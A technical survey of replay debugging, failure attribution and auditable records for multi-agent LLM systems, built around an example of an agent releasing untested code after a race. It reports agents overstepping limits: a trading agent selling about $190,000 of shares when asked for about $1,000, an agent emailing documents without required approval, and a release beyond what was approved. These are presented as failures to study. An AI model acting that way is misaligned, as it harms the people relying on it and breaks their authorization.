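*Replay Debugging for Distributed Applications* (Geels, Altekar and colleagues, 2006) describes liblog, a tool for programs spread across the internet. Some of the machines involved don't run liblog, so nobody can recompute what they sent. Liblog therefore stores the contents of every incoming message, which also lets a developer replay one process without the others. It attaches a Lamport clock to outgoing messages so that developers can line up several replays.

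If a machine without liblog relays a message, the clock value is lost, and the replay may show the message arriving before it was sent. Agents that communicate through an ordinary shared folder would have the same problem.

The debugging tool rr, which began at Mozilla, works on a single machine. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, explain that it records the results of a program's requests to the operating system and the exact points at which execution switches from one thread to another. It runs only one thread at a time, so two threads can never access the same memory at once.

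| Tool | What it stores | How it handles concurrency | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Replay | Order of access to shared objects | Lets processes run in parallel and enforces the recorded order in replay | Under 1% more time in one program |
| liblog | Incoming messages, results of system library calls, thread switches | Runs one thread at a time and puts Lamport clocks on messages between machines | About 18% lower maximum rate for one type of network traffic |
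| rr | Results of operating-system requests, thread switches | Runs one thread at a time | 1.5 to 1.8 times the normal running time for four programs, 7.85 times for a fifth |

The fifth program in rr's test, a software build with eight parallel jobs, ran 3.36 times slower when confined to one processor core, even without recording. Running one thread at a time also changes the schedule, so a bug that appears in normal use may never appear under rr. O'Callahan and colleagues added a "chaos mode" that randomizes some scheduling decisions and reproduces many more bugs.

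These methods only partly suit agents. Instant Replay could leave out the data because its processes would compute the same outputs again. A language model on an ordinary server may not, so an agent recorder has to store the model's replies as well as the order. On a deterministic server, the order and the outside inputs would be enough in principle, but every replay would repeat all the model calls. Running one thread at a time should slow agents only a little, since they spend most of their time waiting for models, but it could slow T's tests more if they are as parallel as that software build.

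Recording everything an operating system does is also more than most investigators need. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) proposed recording only thread scheduling and the messages that components exchange. The tools for agents record even less, only at the points where an agent calls a model or a tool.

### Replaying an agent run up to a chosen step

SymTrace, the replay tool that Luan and colleagues published in August 2026, stores a bundle with six parts:

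- the task
- the initial state
- the configuration
- a graph of which events depended on which
- the order in which the events occurred
- every request to a model or tool, with its result

A replay goes as follows:

1. SymTrace restarts the agent system with the stored task, state and configuration.
2. When the system sends a request to a model or tool, SymTrace intercepts it and compares it with the next entry in the recording. Both the position and the content must match.
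3. If they match, SymTrace returns the stored result. If they don't, it stops and reports the first difference. It never searches ahead for an entry that fits better.
4. At a step chosen by the developer, SymTrace can add advice to the request. This step and everything after it run live.

Luan and colleagues guarantee the replayed part under four conditions. The task, starting state, code and configuration must be the same as in the recorded run. The framework's own code must be deterministic given the recorded results. The recorder must have captured every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state. The replay must check a request's position and content before returning a stored result, and must separately check the content of each reused step.

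Asynchrony makes it harder to capture every scheduling decision, which replay requires. SymTrace records the order of events but uses it only for checking, while the framework's own scheduler still decides which component acts next. If T and E send their requests in a different order during the replay, SymTrace stops. That is better than continuing with the wrong history, but the investigator gets no replay.

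Such a mismatch seems quite likely with concurrent workers, because the replay lacks the delays that produced the original order. T's model might have taken 20 seconds to reply in the original run and E's 90, but both stored replies arrive within milliseconds.

In the experiment described at the start, which used the frameworks AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, replaying a run up to the failing step reproduced the failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% for reruns.

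Replay also helps a developer tell whether a fix worked or a rerun succeeded by chance. When Luan and colleagues restarted the 536 failed tasks up to three times each, without fixing anything, 6.90% succeeded. One of these tasks was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. The agents never obtained the weather records, but in one rerun they guessed 30%, which was the accepted answer. Restarting can also make tasks fail that had previously succeeded, as happened in 85 of 162 such reruns.

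Replaying a run and intervening once, at a step that showed symptoms of failure and with advice matched to those symptoms, repaired 20.15% of the failures. The same procedure at a randomly chosen step, without the evidence of symptoms, repaired only 3.73%, so replay alone does not explain the gain.

### Why one replay in five did not reproduce the failure

The replayed steps matched the recording every time. But SymTrace replays only the steps before the one where the failure occurred, then runs that step and all later ones live, so the failure may not recur. In one case, three replays began identically, but the model then gave three different unsupported answers.

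Tools can also respond differently in a replay. In another task, Wikipedia answered a request during the original run but rejected it during the replay because it had received too many requests.

Most failures happened early, which left little to replay. In 381 of the 536 cases, SymTrace reused only two or three steps. Its advantage over rerunning grew with the number of steps it could reuse:

| Steps reused | Gain in single-run reproduction over rerunning (percentage points) |
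|---|---|
| 2–3 | 9.80 |
| 4–8 | 17.76 |
| 9 or more | 25.69 |

Some reproductions also went uncounted. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and people who checked 72 of its decisions confirmed five errors. In all five, the model had classified a reproduction as a different failure.

The 80.78% therefore measures how often live models and tools repeat a mistake from the same starting point, not how accurately SymTrace replays a run. If every result came from the recording, a correct replay would always end in the same failure, but it could not show whether a repair works.

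### Replaying the untested release

Suppose a recorder stored every model reply and tool result in the run where M released version 2 after T had tested version 1. M read T's "passed", then E's "cleanup done", and decided to release.

When an investigator replays the whole run from stored results, the folder's contents don't affect the replay. T loads version 1 of the files from the recording, even if E's replay has already passed the point where E saved version 2, so T reports "passed" regardless of the order in which E and T are replayed.

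The replay can go wrong at M because, without the arrival order, it may give M "cleanup done" first. M's prompt then differs from the recorded one, and a strict tool such as SymTrace stops. A tool that matches calls only by name and number would continue and return M's old reply, "release", to a prompt that M's model never received. The replay would end in the same failure as the original run but with the wrong history, so an investigator studying why M decided to release would be reading the wrong prompt.

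If the recording includes the arrival order, the replay can hold back E's report until M has received T's. Each of M's prompts then matches the recording, and the investigator can see what M had read when it decided.

The folder matters again once part of the run is live. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a better set of tests would have caught the fault, and lets T and E use a real folder during the replay. T may now load version 2. The six schedules from the first example show how much each piece of recorded order helps, provided the replay enforces it:

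| Order recorded | Schedules still possible | Schedules in which T tests version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 |
| M receives T's report before E's | 3 | 2 |
| T loads the files before E saves | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Recording only M's incoming messages still allows a schedule in which T tests the right version and the failure disappears. Recording both facts leaves two schedules, which differ only in whether T reports before or after E saves. That difference doesn't change anything an agent reads.

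Instant Replay's method would record the missing fact that one agent read version 1 before E replaced it. The replay would then delay E's save until that read had happened. This requires every access to the folder to go through a tool that can record the access and make an agent wait.

If the agents take turns, none of this is necessary. M's instructions fix the order, and M's recorded replies contain those instructions, so the replay can recompute the schedule from them. If a barrier presents results to M in a fixed order, there is no need to record when they arrive at M, but T and E can still race for access to the folder behind the barrier.

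### What other agent tools record

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, which records an agent's network traffic through a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent and the internet. The proxy stores each request and response. During replay, it answers from the store while all outside connections stay blocked. In 250 replays across five workloads, every replay was faithful by the paper's measure, and the median step took 98.3% less time.

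The developer doesn't have to change the agent's code to use agrepl, which, according to its documentation, works with any program started from the command line. The early-stage tool agentrr likewise reruns the agent's real code and supplies every external response from a recording.

A network proxy can't observe two agents on one machine opening the same folder, because those accesses never reach the network. agrepl's documentation describes looking up stored responses but doesn't mention controlling the order in which concurrent agents act. Its replays may be exact for one agent and still allow the race between T and E to end differently.

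*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a runtime that records every goal, model call, tool result and change of state as an event in one log that only grows. The runtime gets the current state by applying the events in order, an approach called event sourcing. Agents react to changes in the shared state and add new events to the log instead of sending each other instructions.

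ActiveGraph records all events in a single sequence, which preserves their order as well as their content. Its strict replay runs the agents' code again, compares the new events with the old ones one at a time, and stops at the first difference. This also exposes code that worked in the original run but breaks the system's rules, for example by reading the clock directly, because such code fails in strict replay.

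A developer can also branch a run at any event. If the developer changes step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps use stored results and need no new model calls.

ActiveGraph finds a stored result by a code computed from the request. For tools, the code depends on the tool's name and arguments, which are not enough to identify the result when the folder is shared. T and M may both call "read the program" with the same arguments and get version 1 and version 2, so a replay also has to use each call's position in the log.

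dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, applies event sourcing to programming projects. Agents can't write files themselves. They submit proposed changes to a conventional program, which checks them, applies them and adds them to the log one at a time. In a test with four agents working concurrently, the system recorded six events within one minute, and the log put them in a single order.

A replay in ESAA rebuilds the project's state and compares it with a stored code to detect discrepancies. It does not retrace what the agents' models read or wrote. The log records when an agent claimed a task and when the system accepted the result, so an investigator could tell that T claimed its task before the system accepted E's change, but could only infer whether T had read the old version.

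Durable execution systems, such as Temporal and DBOS, also keep a history, but they use it to let a long job survive a crash. If M's machine failed after M had read T's report, a durable workflow could feed M's code the recorded results to restore its position, then continue without asking T to test again. *Chronicle* notes that Temporal can also run changed workflow code against a recorded history to check whether the code still fits, and adapts this idea to agents.

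*Chronicle*'s cut-point replay lets a developer choose which calls run live with new code and which return stored results. The live calls can be anywhere in the run, whereas SymTrace runs everything live after one point. But *Chronicle* doesn't record concurrent tool calls. It identifies calls by name and number, such as the second call to the release tool, and checks only that each name occurs as often as before, so the check still passes if two differently named calls swap places. *Chronicle* suggests detecting such swaps by adding a code that depends on the order of the calls.

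| Tool | What it replays from | Concurrent schedules |
|---|---|---|
| SymTrace | Model and tool calls, dependencies, observed order | Records the order and checks it, but doesn't enforce it |
| agrepl | Network requests and responses | Describes no control over the order and can't observe local files |
| ActiveGraph | One log of all events | Records the order of events and checks it in strict replay |
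| ESAA | Log of claims and accepted results | Records the order of acceptance, but not what agents read |
| *Chronicle* | Calls marked by the developer | Excludes concurrent tool calls and can miss reordering |

### Matching text, data and outcome

A replay can match the original run in some respects and differ in others. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured this with 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated environment where agents operate phone, music, payment and other apps. The agents had acted by writing short programs, which Liu and Lu ran again, unchanged, without calling any model.

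They tried two ways of controlling random numbers: setting the seed once at the start, and resetting it before every step. They compared the printed text that the agent would have read, the changes to the apps' databases, and the outcome (the benchmark's verdict and the number of tests passed). A run counted as matching only if two separate replays both matched.

| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed reset before every step |
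|---|---|---|
| Text, database and outcome | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database and outcome | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Outcome only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

With the seed set once, 42 of 71 replays matched in text, database and outcome, and 70 matched at least in outcome. One run did not finish within the time limit, so its final state is unknown.

In 25 runs, the text differed because login tokens had different expiry times. One of these runs did not finish, but the other 24 still ended with the right database and outcome. Ignoring these differences would be reasonable if only the final state matters, but riskier if a live model is to continue the run, since it might react to the different text.

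Four other runs had matching text and outcomes but different data in the phone app. The benchmark's tests check what the task requires, and these differences lay outside the task, so an investigator who compared only the outcomes would have missed them.

Two copies can agree on all three counts and still behave differently afterwards. For one run, both ways of setting the seed produced full matches. Liu and Lu then sent the same password reset request to both copies. The copies printed the same response but stored different data because their random number generators were at different points. When Liu and Lu set the generators to the same point, the difference disappeared.

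Login tokens caused a more serious difference in the same run. In one copy, the seed was reset before every step, so all 20 logins produced the same token. Logging out of the latest session therefore also cancelled the first one, and the app rejected the next request that used the first token. In the other copy, the tokens differed and the request succeeded. Comparing the database changes could not reveal the problem because they didn't include the list of cancelled tokens.

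This is one run, chosen to explain the mechanism, and all 71 runs came from a single old AppWorld version and a 2024 model. The study doesn't show how often hidden state misleads developers, but it shows why the purpose of a replay determines how closely it must match the original run. To explain why M released version 2, an investigator needs the text in M's prompt to match. To test what M would do next, the folder, the login sessions and the random number generator may all have to match too.

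### Actions that a replay skips or repeats

Replaying stored results reproduces what an agent read but doesn't repeat its effects on the outside world. Suppose a developer replays M's run up to the decision to release, adds the instruction "check the version first", and continues live. During the replay, E's call to save version 2 returns the stored result "saved" without saving anything, so the folder still contains version 1. M then releases version 1, which T did test, and the developer may wrongly credit the new instruction for fixing the failure.

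Luan and colleagues list three situations in which this can't happen: the live part doesn't depend on any earlier write, the developer resets the environment and safely carries out the writes again, or the service offers a saved copy of its state from the right moment. They kept all 536 failures in their experiment whether or not one of these applied, so missing writes may account for some of the variation they saw after the replayed steps.

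Carrying out the old actions again risks repeating their effects. Saving the same file twice is usually harmless, but making a payment or sending an e-mail twice is not. *Chronicle* therefore recommends running destructive tools in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can't do lasting damage. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds that an experiment should reset any simulated state between attempts, because the first attempt can otherwise influence the second.

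Crash recovery has a related problem. If the machine fails after a payment has gone out but before the system has recorded it, the resumed job may pay again. ESAA records events before any irreversible effect, which makes an unrecorded payment unlikely, but a crash can then leave a record of a payment that never went out. In either case, the system has to check with the payment service whether the payment went out, or the service has to detect repeated requests.

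### Code that has changed since the recording

After fixing a fault, a developer wants to replay the recording with the repaired program, but the recording was made with the old code. rr can't do this because it repeats the original run instruction by instruction. SymTrace also requires the original code and allows a change only to the request at the chosen step.

ActiveGraph has a permissive mode for this purpose. It uses stored answers for unchanged requests and sends changed ones to the live model. If the developer tells T to name the version it tested, T's prompts change, so T needs live calls. E's prompts stay the same, so E can use its recording. M's next prompt contains T's new report, so M needs a live call too, and the run is largely new from there on.

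The recording may also have no response to a new request. If M now calls a tool to check which version is in the folder, there is no stored response because M didn't make that call in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* concludes that a fixed list of responses isn't enough and that the experiment needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls. The replay could stop, call the real tool, or use a simulated one, and each choice tests something different.

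*Chronicle* avoids much of this by running only the changed part and its consequences. In one of its six test cases, a customer asks for a trade worth about $1,000, but the agent sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's original order and runs the trading tool live in a simulated setting. The test fails with the old tool, which makes the sale, and passes with a repaired tool that blocks it. If the test had also replayed the tool's stored result, the repaired code would never have run, and the test would have reported the sale in both cases.

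*Chronicle* then introduced 192 small errors into the repaired tools of all six cases, one at a time. The tests detected 51 and missed 141. No test based on these recordings could have detected 110 of the missed errors, because the recorded input never reached the altered code or the alteration didn't change the decision. The other 31 changed only details that the tests ignored. None of the missed errors let the recorded harmful action through.

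So a test built from one recording covers only one input and, in an asynchronous system, only one schedule. A repair to M that works when T reports first might fail when E reports first. To cover other schedules, the developer can deliver the recorded reports in every order, as described earlier, as long as M's model runs live and can respond to each order.

### What a recording costs

Model replies and tool results take up most of the space in an agent recording. *Chronicle* used at most 1.44 kilobytes per call in its small test cases, and recording a call in memory took 23 millionths of a second. ESAA's log for 15 hours of work by four agents took up about 15 kilobytes because it contains only short entries about tasks. Recording full prompts takes far more space, about 10 megabytes in the earlier example of a 50-step run.

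Low-level recordings are much larger. At the rates O'Callahan and colleagues measured, rr would store about 2.8 gigabytes per hour of browser tests and 57 gigabytes per hour of software builds. These recordings include details that hardly matter for agents, such as every small file access during a build.

Storing the order of events adds almost nothing to the size of a recording. Instant Replay needed four to eight bytes for each message. At eight bytes, the order of 1,500 tool calls would take up 12 kilobytes.

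## Finding which agent and which step caused a failure

A replay tool lets a developer stop M's run at any step, but the developer still has to choose which one. In the SymTrace experiment, advice given at a step with symptoms of failure repaired far more failed runs than advice given at a random step. Failure attribution is the search for the step that caused a failure and the agent that took it. Researchers have defined the target of this search in two ways, which can give different answers for the same run.

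### The earliest correctable mistake and the point of no return

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, ask which correction would have saved the run. Let Z(τ) = 1 if run τ failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that an agent made at step t, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones to fit. Call the resulting run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

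Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, published in April, look for the point of no return instead:

t* = the smallest t such that every possible continuation after step t fails

The agent that acted at step t* is responsible for the failure. A mistake doesn't count as the cause while a later agent can still catch it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier whose job is to catch such errors lets it through, Chen and colleagues blame the verifier.

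Here is the untested release as a numbered sequence:

1. M assigns the tests to T and the cleanup to E, to run in parallel.
2. T loads version 1.
3. E saves version 2.
4. T reports "passed" without naming a version.
5. E reports "cleanup done".
6. M releases version 2.

Under the correction definition, the answer is M at step 1, because T would have tested version 2 if M had sent E first. But this answer depends on the annotator judging that running the jobs in parallel was a mistake. An annotator who considers it reasonable would instead blame T at step 4, since a version number would have let M notice the mismatch. Under the inevitability definition, the answer is M at step 6, because until then M could still have checked the folder and asked for another test.

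Many failures remain recoverable until the run ends, because an agent that has forgotten something may still remember it at the next step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failed runs of an agent that served simulated airline and retail customers. Only 66 (11.1%) contained an action that put the goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, and the failure label marks where it stopped.

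### How accurately models find the agent and the step

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for one question, and the last is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step, which took them 84 hours in total. Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the same answers in three ways:

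- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it notices.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half.

In May 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. The next table shows how step accuracy has improved since then on the two parts of the benchmark. The run lengths and guessing rates come from *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026), and the other figures come from Naagarajan and Streif.

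| | Algorithm-generated systems | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 126 | 58 |
| Average steps per run | 8.7 | 51.6 |
| Random guess | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Best fixed rule | 16% (always the first step) | 12% (always the last step) |
| Best result in 2025 paper | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Best published result by October 2026 | 52% | 28% |

Accuracy has at least doubled on both parts, but the best systems still name the wrong step in about half of the short runs and nearly three quarters of the long ones.

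The table includes fixed rules because a method can score well without reading anything. On three groups of customer-service failures, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because the labels usually marked the point where the agent gave up. When they counted only failures where replay could verify a point of no return, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

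Part of the low accuracy comes from the logs. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not what they read, and Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably attributed from such logs. They built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs from three systems, including all prompts, tool results and settings. These are the results for a diagnosing agent that could look things up in the trace and knew the correct answer to the task:

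| What the diagnosing agent could use | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The full trace and the ability to rerun parts of it | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The 76% gain that Chen and colleagues report from fuller traces is a relative increase, from 17% to 30%. Early mistakes were hardest to find. In Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% for mistakes in the first third of the run and 52% for those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan often has no visible effect until later work fails.

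Logging full prompts probably matters even more for asynchronous runs, because a log of outputs alone can't show which reports M had read when it decided to release.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the diagnosing model more evidence. The system derives rules from the tools' descriptions, any written policies and the run so far, then checks every step against them. For example, when a tool returns a list of T-shirts, a rule requires the number the agent reports to match the list. A model then reads the violations and identifies the step that caused the failure. With GPT-5, it identified the right step in 82.5% of runs of a cloud-repair system, but those runs typically had only three steps. On Magentic-One runs, which had a median of 33 steps, it did so in 36.4%.

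### Experts disagree too

All these accuracies measure agreement with human labels, which depend on how the labelers define the step that caused a failure. Barke and colleagues label the earliest failure from which the agents don't recover. In one Magentic-One run, Who&When labels a failure that the coordinator later got around by switching to another worker. Barke and colleagues label a later step, where the coordinator relied on a file path it had invented, so a method that matched one benchmark's label for this run would be scored as wrong on the other.

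Experts often disagree even when they use the same definition. Two common measures of agreement, kappa and alpha, are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before discussing their differences, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached an alpha of 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step. The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. Barke and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs, though a detailed checklist probably helped.

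*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 logs. The experts differed on the step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The paper concludes that many failures have several defensible causes, and that models do much better if the benchmark accepts more than one answer. The study also sampled each model several times, which gave it more chances to match an expert's answer.

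MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, labels whole runs, which avoids the dispute over steps. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 traces from seven frameworks into 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that MAST's automatic annotator matched expert labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. This makes MAST useful for counting common problems, but not for locating them. A label also doesn't establish what caused a run to fail, because Cemri and colleagues often found verification failures in successful runs as well, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*.

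An annotator could classify M's release under verification, because M didn't check the version, or under misalignment, because E's change made T's report outdated. Barke and colleagues assign each run only one of nine categories, such as misreading a tool's output or inventing information. None of the nine is about timing, so an annotator would have to record the race as an agent's error of judgment. Statistics based on such labels will therefore tend to undercount races.

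### Changing one event and running on

An investigator can use counterfactual replay to test whether a labeled step caused the failure. This means restoring the state just before the step, changing the step, letting the agents continue and comparing the outcomes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that every claim about what in an agent's history caused its behavior should rest on such a test, because an investigator can't tell from a transcript alone whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

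A replay needs several continuations because the models may answer differently each time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the steps before step k as recorded, has the same model make the decision at step k again, and continues the run K times. If most of the continuations now succeed, the decision at step k mattered.

Some of them would have succeeded anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore add a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues from there. They ran five continuations of each kind and measured

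causal repair = share of successes with the new action − share of successes with the original action

In one experiment, 13 current models were each asked to correct one step in each of 62 failed runs of a single agent doing office work for a simulated online shop. A correction's causal repair is the success rate of five continuations from the corrected step minus the success rate of five from the original step. One run had 44 steps and failed because of a faulty e-mail to a customer. Nine models rewrote the e-mail at step 43. With the original e-mail, one of five continuations succeeded. With the rewritten e-mail, all five succeeded for seven of the models, a causal repair of +80 points, and four of five succeeded for the other two. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42 instead. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund, so its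 causal repair was −60 points.

Over all 62 runs, the best model, Grok 4.7, reached +51.3 points, but the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. The placebo, which repeated the original action at a random step, led to success 27.7% of the time. Without it, a method would get credit for chance successes. *CausalFlow* (2026) can have this problem because it counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If a run has a 10% chance of succeeding anyway, five attempts produce at least one success 41% of the time.

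A model that agrees with other models about which step caused a failure can't necessarily repair the run. GPT-6 Astra picked the other models' most common choice of step in 87% of runs, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth in causal repair.

Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so an irrelevant step can appear to matter. For example, even if T's choice of which file to open first is irrelevant, redoing it gives M another chance to check the version later. To address this, Shah picks the latest step at which deciding again still clearly changes the outcome. In M's run, that would be the decision to release, which is also the answer under the inevitability definition.

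A single step may not be enough to explain the failure. Suppose the wrong release happens only if T leaves out the version number and M doesn't look in the folder, and each of them makes its mistake in 30% of fresh attempts. The chance of the wrong release is then

- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if both decide again
- 0.3 if one mistake stays as recorded and the other agent decides again
- 1 if both mistakes stay as recorded

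Keeping T's mistake raises the chance of failure by 0.21 if M decides again and by 0.70 if M's mistake also stays. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages these two increases and gives T 0.455. M gets the same, and together they account for the whole increase from 0.09 to 1. Shah tested the method on an artificial model with the same total, 0.91, and got estimates of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps. Shah reports no such check on failures of real agents, where the true shares are unknown.

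All this assumes that the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a model. The continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. When they restored that too, every continuation matched the original run. Copies of the same saved state always agreed with each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the fault.

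### Predicting which events are worth replaying

Testing every step is expensive. With five continuations per step, a run of 50 steps needs 250 partial reruns. A rerun from the first step repeats all 50 steps and a rerun from the last repeats only one, so the total is

5 × (50 + 49 + … + 1) = 6,375 steps

A run of 200 steps needs 1,000 reruns, totaling 100,500 steps. The number of reruns grows in proportion to the length of the run, but the number of model calls grows roughly with the square of the length. Trying several changes at each step multiplies both numbers.

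In June 2026, Cha and colleagues presented a way to predict the most influential events in a run without replaying it. To get training data, they replayed a large collection of runs, removing one event at a time and measuring how much the rest of the run changed. They then trained a small program to predict the size of that change from 13 features, such as how central an event is in the flow of messages, whether the agents disagreed and whether the event stored something in memory. The program takes milliseconds and doesn't call a language model.

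Their main measure, Branch Recall@5, is the share of the most influential events that appear among the program's five picks. The program scored 0.93 on kinds of runs that weren't in the training data, compared with 0.73 for an earlier formula that also needed no replay. Five random picks scored 0.45. A developer could replay just the five picks, which would reduce the 1,000 reruns in the example to 25.

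Most of the test runs were adapted from question-answering, summarizing and programming exercises, so the program may do worse on real agent systems. Cha and colleagues also assume that replay is deterministic and that the events form one ordered sequence. An event can also be influential without being a mistake. If E had never saved version 2, M would have released version 1, which T had tested. E's save would therefore rank high, although E did exactly what M asked.

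### Concurrent mistakes have no earliest step

Zhang et al. and Chen et al. both assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, which *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes as the standard protocol. The low step accuracies therefore come from runs whose steps already form a single sequence, so attribution is hard even without asynchrony.

Asynchrony adds a problem with the definitions themselves, though this is an inference from their wording, not a published result. Suppose E overwrites the program with a broken version and another worker, F, deletes the only backup to free disk space, neither knowing what the other is doing. Either action alone would be harmless because one good copy would remain, but together they destroy the program.

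| Order in the log | Earliest correctable mistake | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| E overwrites, then F deletes | E | F |
| F deletes, then E overwrites | F | E |

When two concurrent actions cause a failure only in combination, the two definitions identify different agents as the cause, and both answers switch if the log lists the actions in the opposite order. Accurate clocks would show only which agent happened to be faster, not which one caused the failure.

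A better answer would name both actions and say that neither causally preceded the other. Vector clocks can supply that information, and some existing answer formats can accommodate it. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents with several steps each. For the debate system DyLAN, *BLADE* (2026) uses labels that name an agent and a round instead of a single step. Such labels would suit frameworks that run agents in rounds, where the order within a round has no meaning.

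### When only the schedule changes

If an investigator replays M's failed run with the same instructions and decisions but makes E save before T loads the files, the release is sound. Changing the order is enough to prevent the failure, yet both definitions require an agent and a step. No agent chose the order, which depended on how quickly the servers and tools responded.

One can reasonably hold M responsible for the failure because it allowed both orders, but that doesn't explain why the same plan works in one run and fails in the next. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that interacting controllers can cause accidents even when every component works as designed, though it doesn't discuss schedules.

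An investigator could treat the schedule as one more possible cause and measure its share. Suppose T loads before E saves in half of all runs, and M skips the check in 30% of fresh attempts:

| Kept as in the failed run | Chance of the wrong release |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| The order only | 0.3 |
| M's decision only | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley value for the order is the average of 0.3 − 0.15 and 1 − 0.5, or 0.325. For M's decision it is the average of 0.5 − 0.15 and 1 − 0.3, or 0.525. So the order accounts for about 38% of the increase and M's decision for about 62%. The shares depend on how often the harmful order occurs, which a developer would have to measure. They are useful because the two causes need different repairs. Better instructions might get M to check more often, but only a change to the plan or the framework can rule out the harmful order.

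Ordinary counterfactual replay can confuse the two. If a developer has T's model answer again, the new answer may be longer, so T loads the files later and finds version 2. The release is then sound, and the method attributes this to T's new wording, although the delay caused it. A placebo removes random variation in timing, but not a delay that the new answer itself causes. Separating the effects requires testing the old and the new answer under both orders, with a replay tool that can enforce an order; SymTrace, for example, can only check it.

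No published study appears to compare how accurately people or models attribute failures in synchronous and asynchronous runs of the same system. Zeng and colleagues ran the same tasks with batched and asynchronous delivery, so their benchmark could supply the runs, but they measured the coordinators' success and responses, not failure attribution. The comparison would also need failures with known causes. *ReCast* (2026) describes a benchmark, Who&When Pro, that produces such failures by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. Researchers could insert the same errors under both kinds of delivery, but they would also have to insert delays to cover failures caused by the schedule.

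## Records that an outside auditor can trust

Developers usually trust the log when they replay a run or look for the step that caused a failure, but an outside auditor can't, because the company under investigation wrote it. A regulator who wants to know why M released version 2 needs records that would reveal any omissions or later changes by the company.

### Four tests for an audit record

A debugging log only has to help the people who keep it. If an entry is missing, they can add more logging and run the program again. An audit record has to pass four tests:

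1. Is it complete? A log of M's messages fails, because it lacks T's and E's visits to the folder.
2. Is it in the right order? An auditor must be able to tell whether T loaded the files before E saved.
3. Would an outsider notice if someone had altered it?
4. Does it show what each agent was authorized to do? If a person allowed M to release "the program", nobody can tell whether that covered version 2. If the approval named version 1, M clearly exceeded it.

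The auditor also needs a precise claim to check. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) says that before anyone looks at the evidence, the company and the auditor should settle the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. For example, "Our agents only release tested code" is too vague, but an auditor can check "Before each release in March, T had reported a pass for that same version."

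One clear exception contradicts such a claim. To support it, the auditor must know that no release is missing from the records. If the auditor can neither contradict nor support the claim, it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

Zhao illustrates this with invented records from a firm whose agent sends documents by email. The policy requires a person to approve each recipient and attachment in advance through a separate authorization server. For one email, the agent's chat window logged that a user had clicked "confirm", but the server's complete log contains no approval. The email therefore broke the policy, and this one case contradicts the firm's claim. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour. Nobody can tell whether it was approved, so counting it as a violation would be a mistake.

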